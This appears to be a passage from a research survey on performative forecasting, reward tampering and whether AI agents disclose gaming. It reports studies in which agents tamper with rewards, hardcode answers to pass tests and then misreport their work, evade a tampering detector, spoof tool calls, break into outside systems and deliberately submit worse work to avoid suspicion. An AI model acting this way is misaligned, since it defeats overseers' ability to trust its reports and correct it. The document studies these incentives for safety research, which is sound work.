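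If every report of 0.2 or more triggers a review and lower reports never do, no fixed point exists, because reports below 0.2 leave the risk at 0.3 and all others reduce it to 0. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, discuss the same problem for epidemic forecasts that prompt social distancing. They suggest asking for conditional forecasts. In the coding example, the agent would report a 0.3 chance of a fault without a review and a 0 chance with one, and both stay correct whatever the developers decide. But Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct conditional forecasts, because the agent can still influence which condition occurs.

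### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues study an agent that knows *f* and gives whatever report maximizes its expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they find cases where *f* has exactly one fixed point but another report has a higher expected score. If *f* is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

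They also prove an upper bound on the error. For a yes-or-no forecast,

|*q* − *f*(*q*)| ≤ influence × slope / curvature.

The influence is how fast the true probability changes with the report. The slope and curvature describe the scoring rule's bowl-shaped curve. Under the quadratic rule, the bound equals the influence times the distance between the report and 0.5, so the error is at most half the influence. In the first bank example, the influence is 0.5 and the bound is 0.25, but the actual error is 0.10 because the agent cannot report less than 0.

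For yes-or-no forecasts, designers who know an upper limit on the influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. The proof uses an exponential curve, whose slope can be small relative to its curvature everywhere. With the curve *e*^(50*q*), the agent reports a 0.22 chance of a run at the first bank, and the true chance is 0.21.

With this curve, however, a small misreport lowers the agent's expected reward about 17 million times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/3, so training would give the agent almost no incentive to report low risks accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. At the bank with three fixed points, the exponential rule also rewards a report near 0.9 more than one near 0.1, so the agent would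 be nearly honest and still push the bank towards a run.

When a forecast influences the event it predicts and that event has more than two possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small. Even when the influence is slight, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports under the quadratic rule in 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The best report was, on average, a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. These figures describe an ideal agent that knows its influence exactly, so they measure the incentive rather than the behaviour of a trained system.

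### Audits and repeated outcomes

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a penalty for failing an audit. In one of Chan's models, making a report moves the true chance part of the way from its original value towards the reported value. The first bank example fits this model, with an original chance of 0.2 that moves halfway to the report. The expected audit penalty is (*A*/2)(*q* − 0.2)², where *A* measures the severity of the audits. The report that minimises the total of this penalty and the loss of 0.1 + 0.3*q* is 0.2 − 0.3/*A*, or 0 if that is negative.

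If *A* is 1.5, the agent still reports 0. It reports 0.10 if *A* is 3 and 0.19 if *A* is 30, and no finite penalty brings the report to 0.2. Chan proves that this failure occurs under every strictly proper scoring rule unless the original chance is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy and instead give the agent a constant reward, minus the audit penalty. The agent then does best to report 0.2. But the penalty depends on the distance between the report and the original chance, so the auditor must know something about that chance. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithmic system. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward during training, but only for events whose probability they can establish in some other way.

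An audit against the original chance does not always favour a fixed point. In Chan's second model, confident forecasts push the outcome towards even odds, as when supporters of an apparently certain election winner stay at home. An expert who reports the original chance passes the audit, but the forecast becomes inaccurate once voters react to it.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a report by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probabilities it produces. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes under the same report, *y*₁ and *y*₂, are enough, because the product (*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂) averages (*q* − *f*)², the squared difference between the reported probability *q* and the probability *f* that the report produces. This average doesn't depend on how unpredictable the outcome is, so the agent gains nothing by making the outcome more or less predictable. Under this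 score, the best report in the first bank example is 0.2. Getting the second outcome requires a rerun, which developers can do with a simulated task but not with a real bank's week.

### Which training methods favour which report

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider agents that ignore their own influence. A report is performatively stable if it is the best report for the probability it produces, holding that probability fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. In the first bank example, a forecaster who repeatedly updates the report to match the latest chance of a run approaches the fixed point of 0.2. A report of 0 produces a chance of 0.1, a report of 0.1 produces a chance of 0.15, and so on.

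Gradient training directly on the score has a similar effect. After seeing the outcome *y*, the algorithm differentiates the loss (*q* − *y*)² with respect to *q*, treating *y* as a constant. The derivative is 2(*q* − *y*), which averages to *q* − 0.2 in the bank example, so training settles around 0.2. An algorithm that instead reduces the expected loss, 0.1 + 0.3*q*, lowers the report to 0.

Policy-gradient methods reduce the expected loss. If the agent reports 0 half the time and 0.2 half the time, its average loss is 0.13. Reporting 0 gives a loss 0.03 below that average, so it has an advantage of +0.03. Oesterheld and colleagues say that Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible report, also leads to the score-maximising report. So does a search over learning algorithms that selects the one with the highest total score. A language model trained by policy gradient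 on the scores of its forecasts has the same incentive.

The incentive affects training only if different reports lead to different outcomes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a language model makes several forecasts for a question, and each earns a score based on the actual outcome. If the event happened before the model made its forecasts, no forecast can improve its score by changing the outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026), which studies another forecasting agent, proves that maximizing the forecasting score is equivalent to closing two gaps, one in the information the agent gathers and one in how it reports that information. This equivalence would fail in the bank example, where an inaccurate report earns the highest score.

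The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a training setup in which a model forecasts the answers to questions about future events and receives its reward after the questions resolve. If people acted on the forecasts in the meantime, any effect their actions had on the outcomes would also affect the reward.

Even then, comparing forecasts with each other could weaken the incentive. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses the group's average score as the baseline. If all the forecasts in a group share one outcome, making that outcome easier to predict raises their scores by similar amounts, and subtracting the baseline removes most of the gain. Hudson (2024) proves a related result in *Joint Scoring Rules* for two or more predictors that advise on a decision. If each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the others'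 average score, the predictors have no incentive to influence the decision.

Hudson suggests that a model trained on historical data might also try to influence future events if it enters a setting where it knows it can affect the outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that selecting saved versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment would favour versions that influence events. Their proposed training process uses only a fixed dataset and excludes such feedback.

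### Tests on trained predictors

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning algorithms exploit their influence on later data. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for each is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other constant at the next step, so the program can accept a larger error now to reduce its error later.

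Ordinary gradient training almost never exploited this. Population-based training often did, especially with large populations. It trains many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In a separate test, Q-learning traded immediate reward for later reward in three of five runs, even though its settings gave later reward no weight. The effects in both tests are delayed, whereas a bank forecast changes the same outcome it is scored on.

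Hudson's experiment is closer to the bank example. Small neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker, who tended to choose the actions with the best predicted results. Hudson deliberately included the predictions' effect on that choice in the training gradient. The networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's gains levelled off. When Hudson instead trained networks to outscore copies of themselves, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision-maker's gains kept rising.

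No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on forecasts that change the events they predict, so it is unknown whether such a model would learn to steer events to get a better score.

There is evidence that people can react to AI forecasts in the way this incentive requires. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment where 201 people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two after an AI had predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, participants adapted their behaviour and the predictions became more accurate, but accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one. The AI followed a fixed prediction policy in each case, so the experiment did not test whether a predictor would learn to exploit its influence.

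## Why an agent that tampers with its reward gains by silence

An agent's report can affect its own reward as well as outside events such as a bank run. Suppose the coding agent has edited the expected answers in the test file. If the developers ask and it admits the edit, they restore the file and the agent loses the reward the edit produced. If it denies the edit, the tests keep passing and the agent keeps that reward.

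### Changing the reward function or its inputs

The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. The coding agent tampers with the reward function by editing the expected answers. It would tamper with the reward function's inputs if it made the test program read a saved list of correct results instead of the real output of the code being tested.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate both types of tampering. An agent on the grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the intended reward at each step is one point for every diamond in the area minus one for every rock. In the version for reward function tampering, one tile holds the value of a diamond and another holds the value of a rock. The agent flips a tile's value between +1 and −1 by standing on it. The values start out wrong, so the agent is rewarded for rocks instead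 of diamonds. A user stands on another tile, and visiting the user resets both values to the intended ones.

The designers expect the agent to pass the user and stay off the value tiles. An agent that maximizes its observed reward will instead set both values to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes 2 points per step, while the intended reward is 0.

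In the input-tampering version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to that view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still works as written, but the agent doesn't have to move the real diamond.

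Both definitions depend on what the designers intended. An agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but the designers allowed for that, so it isn't tampering. Nobody could identify tampering from the grid and the observed rewards alone.

### Causal paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse the grid with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. In a diagram, the agent can have such a goal only for items on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

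Let *A*₁ be the action at step 1, *S*₂ the resulting state of the grid and *R*₂ the reward at step 2. The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving a diamond, along the path *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂. Reward function tampering follows *A*₁ → Θᴿ₂ → *R*₂, where Θᴿ₂ is the values on the two tiles. Input tampering follows *A*₁ → Θᴼ₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂, where *O*₂ is the camera view and Θᴼ₂ describes how the view relates to the real grid.

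An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it, even though the diagram would still contain the path. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that the agent has one.

### Adding a report

In this model, the values on the tiles can change because of the agent's last action or because the user corrects them. A report is an action, so the diagram needs no new arrow for it. Suppose the agent flips the rock value at step 1 and can tell the user about it at step 2. If it tells the user, the user resets the value and the agent loses its points for rocks, along the path *A*₂ → Θᴿ₃ → *R*₃. The agent keeps those points by staying silent, so withholding the report is an instrumental goal, provided the user would not have found out anyway.

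This extension is an inference, because Everitt and colleagues do not model spoken reports. The closest behaviour in their grid is an agent walking around the user so that the user never corrects the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, though without an experiment, that an agent able to tamper with its reward would have a reason to deceive people, since they might shut it down if they discovered the tampering. That argument concerns a speculative agent that could eventually take control from humans, but an agent would need much less ability to have an incentive to keep quiet about a flipped tile.

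An agent can also gain by silence when it has not tampered at all. One proposed remedy for reward function tampering is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function. Changing the reward function then gains the agent nothing directly, because it would still score the result by its current values. But its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has then. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that plans for this TI-considering (TI stands for time-inconsistency, the change in what the agent pursues). In the grid, such an agent starts with a reward for rocks, avoids the user so that its reward function stays the same, and gathers rocks. If it could talk, it would have a similar reason not to mention that its reward function looked wrong.

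A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the function so that the agent gathers diamonds as intended. It likewise has no reason to hide a fault in the function if the user would respond only by correcting it. But if the user would also remove the rocks from the goal area, reporting the fault would change the grid, and the agent would again gain by staying silent.

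In another design, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user intended. If it knows the corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. It would presumably also volunteer a report if it could learn more about the task from the user's reply. But the designers must specify in advance how corrections relate to intentions, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

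### What an admission would have to earn

Whether an agent gains by hiding its tampering depends on the rewards and the probability of detection. Suppose honest work earns the agent a reward of 6. Tampering earns 10 if nobody finds out, and 0 if the developers detect it or the agent admits it. If the developers detect tampering with probability 0.2, an agent that tampers and keeps quiet expects 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than the 6 from honest work or the 0 from admitting the tampering.

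The developers could give the agent a bonus for admitting that it tampered. The bonus would have to be at least 8 for admitting to beat silence. But with any bonus above 6, the agent does better by tampering on purpose and admitting it than by working honestly, so no bonus can encourage admissions without also encouraging tampering. With a bonus of 7, the agent tampers and keeps quiet, and with a bonus of 9, it tampers and admits it.

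If *d* is the probability of detection, silent tampering is worth 10(1 − *d*), which falls to 6 when *d* reaches 0.4.

| Probability of detection | Value of silent tampering | Payments that satisfy both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 8 | none |
| 0.4 | 6 | exactly 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 to 6 |

Rewarding admissions can work only when detection alone makes honest work at least as good as silent tampering, so it can't replace detection here. It can still help with an agent that has tampered anyway, perhaps because training samples actions at random or because the agent misjudged the risk. At *d* = 0.5, that agent expects a reward of 5 if it stays silent, so it does better to admit the tampering if admission earns 5.5. Honest work is still the best choice overall.

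Penalties for concealment lower the expected reward for silence. If the developers subtract 10 when they detect tampering that the agent did not admit, silence at *d* = 0.2 is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and a reward of 6 is just enough to match it. False alarms weaken the effect of the penalty. If the checks also flag 5% of honest work and the developers impose the same penalty, honest work is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2, and silent tampering is again the better choice.

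### Rewards that read the agent's belief state

Detection would matter less if tampering did not increase the reward. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what its camera shows.

The proposal applies to an agent with a predictive model, a component that uses past observations and actions to predict future observations. The model summarizes the past in a belief state, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of rocks and diamonds. The reward depends on how many diamonds are in the goal area according to this belief state. The camera affects the reward only through the belief state.

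Suppose the agent covers its view with fake diamonds. The camera now shows four diamonds, but the history that the model summarizes includes the agent's visits to the tile that produces fakes. An accurate belief state still places the real diamond outside the goal area, so the agent earns nothing. Keeping track of the real diamond helps the model predict what the camera will show if the agent clears its view again.

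The agent might instead try to change the predictive model. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would treat these two encodings of the same belief as opposite beliefs. Everitt and colleagues make two claims about this, both of which assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions.

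Under these assumptions, a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), because a changed model could lead its future self to pursue something else. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model (Claim 9), provided it also plans as if its future self would learn nothing about the world from the changed model. The privacy assumption is hard to meet when people monitor the agent. If a person reads the belief state and steps in when it shows misconduct, the belief state affects the world directly, so neither claim applies.

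Claim 9 also doesn't guarantee that the reward function reads the belief state correctly. If the function treats "the diamond is next to the goal area" as "the diamond is in the goal area", the agent can get full reward by leaving the diamond next to the area. The agent has then gamed the reward, even though its belief is accurate and it has tampered with nothing. The belief state will also lack relevant facts if the agent's observations never reveal whether the task is complete.

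Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the task has clearly been completed, which gives it a reason to gather evidence. This rule can also give the agent a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the coding agent earns a reward if its belief state gives the program at least a 90% chance of being correct. At 70%, the agent has a reason to run more tests, but at 95% it has a reason to stop, because another test could make it lose the reward and couldn't increase it.

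An agent's belief state is separate from what it reports. In the terms used for the coding agent, the reward function reads *p* from the agent's internal numbers, while *q*, the risk the agent states, is still an action like any other. An agent that correctly believes the diamond is outside the goal area can still tell the user that it is inside, if saying so brings some benefit.

Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine whether designers can give agents an incentive to have transparent beliefs. Their analysis contains no such incentive. If an agent does not tamper with its predictive model, the relation between the world and its belief states stays stable, so people could in principle learn to interpret those states. But the belief state may be the internal state of a neural network, and training a network only to predict observations does not reward it for being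 easy to interpret.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead let the agent tamper with its feedback but designed the training so that tampering would not reinforce itself.

The agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's score for a possible action. The score already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only needs to maximize the immediate score. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores the action the agent takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback also inflates its own score. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score.

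Suppose the supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent observes next. In ordinary training, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. In decoupled training, suppose the agent carries out each action half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the score for every query, so work averages 6 and tampering averages 5, the same 1-point lead that work would have without any corruption.

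The proof for policy gradients follows the same reasoning. Each update is proportional to (δ + *c*)∇log π(*k* | *s*), where δ is the true approval of the query *k* and *c* is the corruption. Because *c* does not depend on *k*, its average contribution is the average of *c* times the average of ∇log π(*k* | *s*). The second average is always 0 because the probabilities of all queries add up to 1.

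The proof requires a corruption that adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this requirement too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. A false report could work this way if it persuaded the supervisor that tampering is harmless. In the example, if tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries average 5 while work gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper.

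### The 2020 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *REALab*. The simulation has no protected channel for rewards. It stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it from then on.

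In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They judged performance by the true points.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
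| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Two agents that learned by imitation each tampered in 8% of episodes, but they too trained on feedback they could not alter. The 6% in the last row is how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so, and decoupled policy gradient matched that rate.

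Most of the drop from 78% came with ordinary approval training. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling then removed another 12 to 14 percentage points. However, the supervisor was close to ideal, because the approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. Most results are also averages of only two training runs. The blocks don't exactly satisfy the proof's assumption about corruption, so the low tampering rates found in the experiment don't follow from the proof.

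The detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers first tried it on a standard agent that had not trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering. That agent learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. A probability of detection measured before training can therefore be far too high for the agent that training produces. Using it would then underestimate what the agent gains by silence, and any reward for admissions based on it would be wrong.

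### Later tests

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that at any step, this agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of them.

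Their theorem, applied to reports, implies that a MONA agent gains nothing by staying silent about tampering if admitting it would only lead the overseer to correct its reward at a later step. The agent still gains by denying the tampering if an admission would lower the overseer's approval of the report itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe.

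The researchers tested MONA on a grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn 2, minus a small penalty for each step. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. In a separate task, the researchers based the approval on how well a frozen agent did when it finished the task. They relate this procedure to decoupled approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent in training learned to exploit the frozen agent.

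*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data accompanying the original work, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA with exact approval ended with none. Heath then replaced the exact approval with scores from simple trained classifiers. The best of these agents never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The training runs were short, with mostly one per setting, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

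*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts an older set of grid-based safety tests for language models. One grid tests input tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can step onto a bucket that makes every plant look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden score, which counts real watering, of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, one of the four models tested, scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with using the bucket, but using it fully would have given an observed reward of about 55. The prompts also did not explain the task or the reward, so a model could have stepped onto the bucket without meaning to raise its reward.

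Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on the tomato grid, but they trained smaller models on a grid where a shortcut brings a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training had not fully converged.

None of these experiments, from REALab to the tomato grid, involved asking the agent what it had done. They show that agents learn to tamper when doing so increases their reward and, in the detector experiment, to tamper in ways that avoid detection. Testing whether an agent that has tampered will also deny it requires agents that can answer questions, which in practice means language models.

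## What language-model agents disclose after gaming a test or tampering

To find out whether reward makes language models deny tampering, researchers could train one model on a task where admitting to tampering lowers its reward, and another on the same task where admitting it has no effect on reward. They would also need evidence, apart from the models' answers, of what each model knew about its own conduct. Each experiment so far does part of this. Most tested the agent in a setting where it had not been trained. The experiments also differ in what they count as disclosure, from a full explanation in the final report to a mention in the reasoning before it.

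### Tampering after a training curriculum

Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic designed a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat, and trained language models on all but the last (*Sycophancy to subterfuge*, 2024). The first tasks rewarded a model for echoing the user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last task, the model could edit a version of its own code to raise its reward.

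The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) and hid the tampering in 7 of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials, so the tampering came from training on the earlier tasks. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it.

The 7 cases are active cover-ups, but a model can also conceal tampering by not mentioning it. In Anthropic's illustration of the result, a model changes its reward to a constant 100 and doesn't tell the user. So the model did not necessarily admit to tampering in the 38 trials without an active cover-up.

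It is also hard to say why the model hid anything. An altered checklist is a false report, so the curriculum had already rewarded misreporting before the model got access to its own code. The model had never earned reward for concealing tampering in the last task, so any concealment there was a habit carried over from earlier training. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for making plans.

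Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded this experiment on whether it measures what it claims to measure, covers all of it, and applies outside the laboratory. It received the middle of three grades, "proceed with caution", on each criterion. They conclude that the experiment makes reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Their main reservation is that such a curriculum may not arise naturally. They add that the low rate reflects how rarely the behaviour emerged spontaneously, not an inability to tamper. These grades concern reward hacking in general, and the evidence on concealment is even more limited because it rests on seven trials.

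### Coding agents that cheated and then wrote a report

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven recent models as coding agents without training any of them. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. In one task, the function had to recognize palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. The agent could run the tests as it worked and submit a report at the end.

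An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or if its final code passed the contradictory test. Each model did every task six times, under three levels of pressure, with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 episodes.

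Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, then judged the reasoning, code and report from each cheating episode. Ozer and Nti counted a label only if both judges assigned it. In its reasoning, the agent recognized the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of the episodes, and called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. In its report, it disclosed the problem at least partly in 55% of the episodes and explained it clearly in 30%. In 22%, it stated or implied that the code followed the specification. In 34%, the agent had recognized the conflict, but its report didn't mention it or was misleading.

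| Model | Cheating episodes (of 120) | Explained the conflict clearly | Disclosed it at least partly | Misrepresented the code | Knew and did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 61% | 15% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 60% | 14% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 59% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 14% | 53% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

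Gemini accounts for 98 of the 159 episodes in which an agent knew of a violation and did not disclose it. On a binary search task, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact list in the test and kept a correct algorithm for all other inputs. It then truthfully reported that all tests passed, but did not mention the added line. Kimi cheated as often as Qwen but disclosed every violation at least partly.

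The partial disclosures are often hard to understand. GPT-5.6 wrote a temperature converter that satisfied a wrong test value for 100°C, and described this in its report as preserving a "calibration expectation". A user who didn't already know about the conflict would probably miss the admission. The disclosure rate is 30% or 55%, depending largely on whether such phrases count. A keyword search that Ozer and Nti had planned to use found disclosure in only 95 reports, while the judges found at least partial disclosure in 259.

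The judges inferred what the agents knew from the agents' reasoning, which is separate from the report but comes from the same model. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the judges saw only the provider's summary of that reasoning, so they may have missed some cases where the agent recognized the conflict. Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, and no human checked the labels.

The experiment also cannot show that the agents kept quiet because silence benefited them, because acceptance depended on the tests and the instructions attached no reward or penalty to the report. In 35% of the cheating episodes, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice, but it may have been concerned only about the code, not the report. The auditor notice reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97% to 75% of episodes and Kimi's from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek and Qwen considered detection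 far more often when given the notice, but cheated about as often as they did without it.

Some agents may not have thought they were doing anything wrong, because the instructions did not give either the tests or the specification priority. Ozer and Nti ran another 280 episodes in which they told the agents that the specification took priority. No model cheated, and in 279 episodes the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. Ozer and Nti conclude that the earlier cheating reflected how each model resolved an unclear instruction. But they also asked the agents to explain the conflict and told them that reporting it was "an acceptable outcome". This removed a possible disadvantage of honesty as well as the ambiguity, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

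Asking the models in advance how they would act would not have identified the ones that cheated. GPT-5.6 and Kimi each faced 200 hypothetical work dilemmas and never chose a shortcut, but they cheated in 86% and 69% of the coding episodes, respectively.

### Altered records and deliberately worse work

The agents in these coding tasks could not alter the logs of their actions, but agents with more access have tried to. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation in which Wijk and colleagues (2026) found spoofed tool calls (faked requests to use software tools) in about 7% of transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

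*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) quotes an episode from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The submission itself was misleading, even without a false statement in a report.

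This is a single episode, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. The figures from the Hugging Face investigation describe attempts to falsify records, so they don't indicate how many of those agents would have admitted the break-in if asked.

### Presenting a shortcut as a success

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks in which cheating was optional. In one task, the agent had to predict a number for each row of a table, and many rows came from the same source, such as a single user or device. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could average a source's earlier values instead of learning a pattern that would work for new sources. This raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources.

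Two judge models both classified 681 of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. A third model read what the agent had written in those runs. In 291 of them (43%), the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In 113 (17%), it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. In 225 (33%), it discussed only general concerns, such as whether the model would work on new data. The remaining 52 runs showed no sign of awareness or had no usable text.

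The 43% is not comparable with the 34% of cheating coding agents that knew and did not disclose. An agent that writes "the program averages each device's earlier values" has disclosed its method. It has left out only the warning that the method fails for new devices, which an expert reader could work out. A cheating coding agent that reports only that all tests passed gives the reader no information from which to infer the cheating.

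*BAITBENCH* also doesn't measure belief separately from the report, because the judge inferred awareness from the agent's own prose. An agent that recognized the shortcut but didn't mention it would count as unaware. The instructions may also have encouraged favourable accounts, since they asked for a few sentences on the final solution and "why it worked best". The write-up did not affect the agent's score, and the researchers did not train the agents on these tasks.

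In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues told agents not to rely on reward-hacking shortcuts and to report any they suspected. Reward hacking fell only from 60% to 54% with this warning, but write-ups became more honest even when agents still hacked. In 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked its reward both with and without the warning, the warning reduced the share of write-ups that presented the shortcut as a success from 55.5% to 36.6% and raised the share that called the method invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%.

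### Hacks that the reasoning leaves out

Some researchers look for disclosure in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes an influential study by Chen and colleagues (2025), who placed six kinds of hints in models' prompts. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues also found that models left reward hacks out of their reasoning even without being trained against a monitor that reads it.

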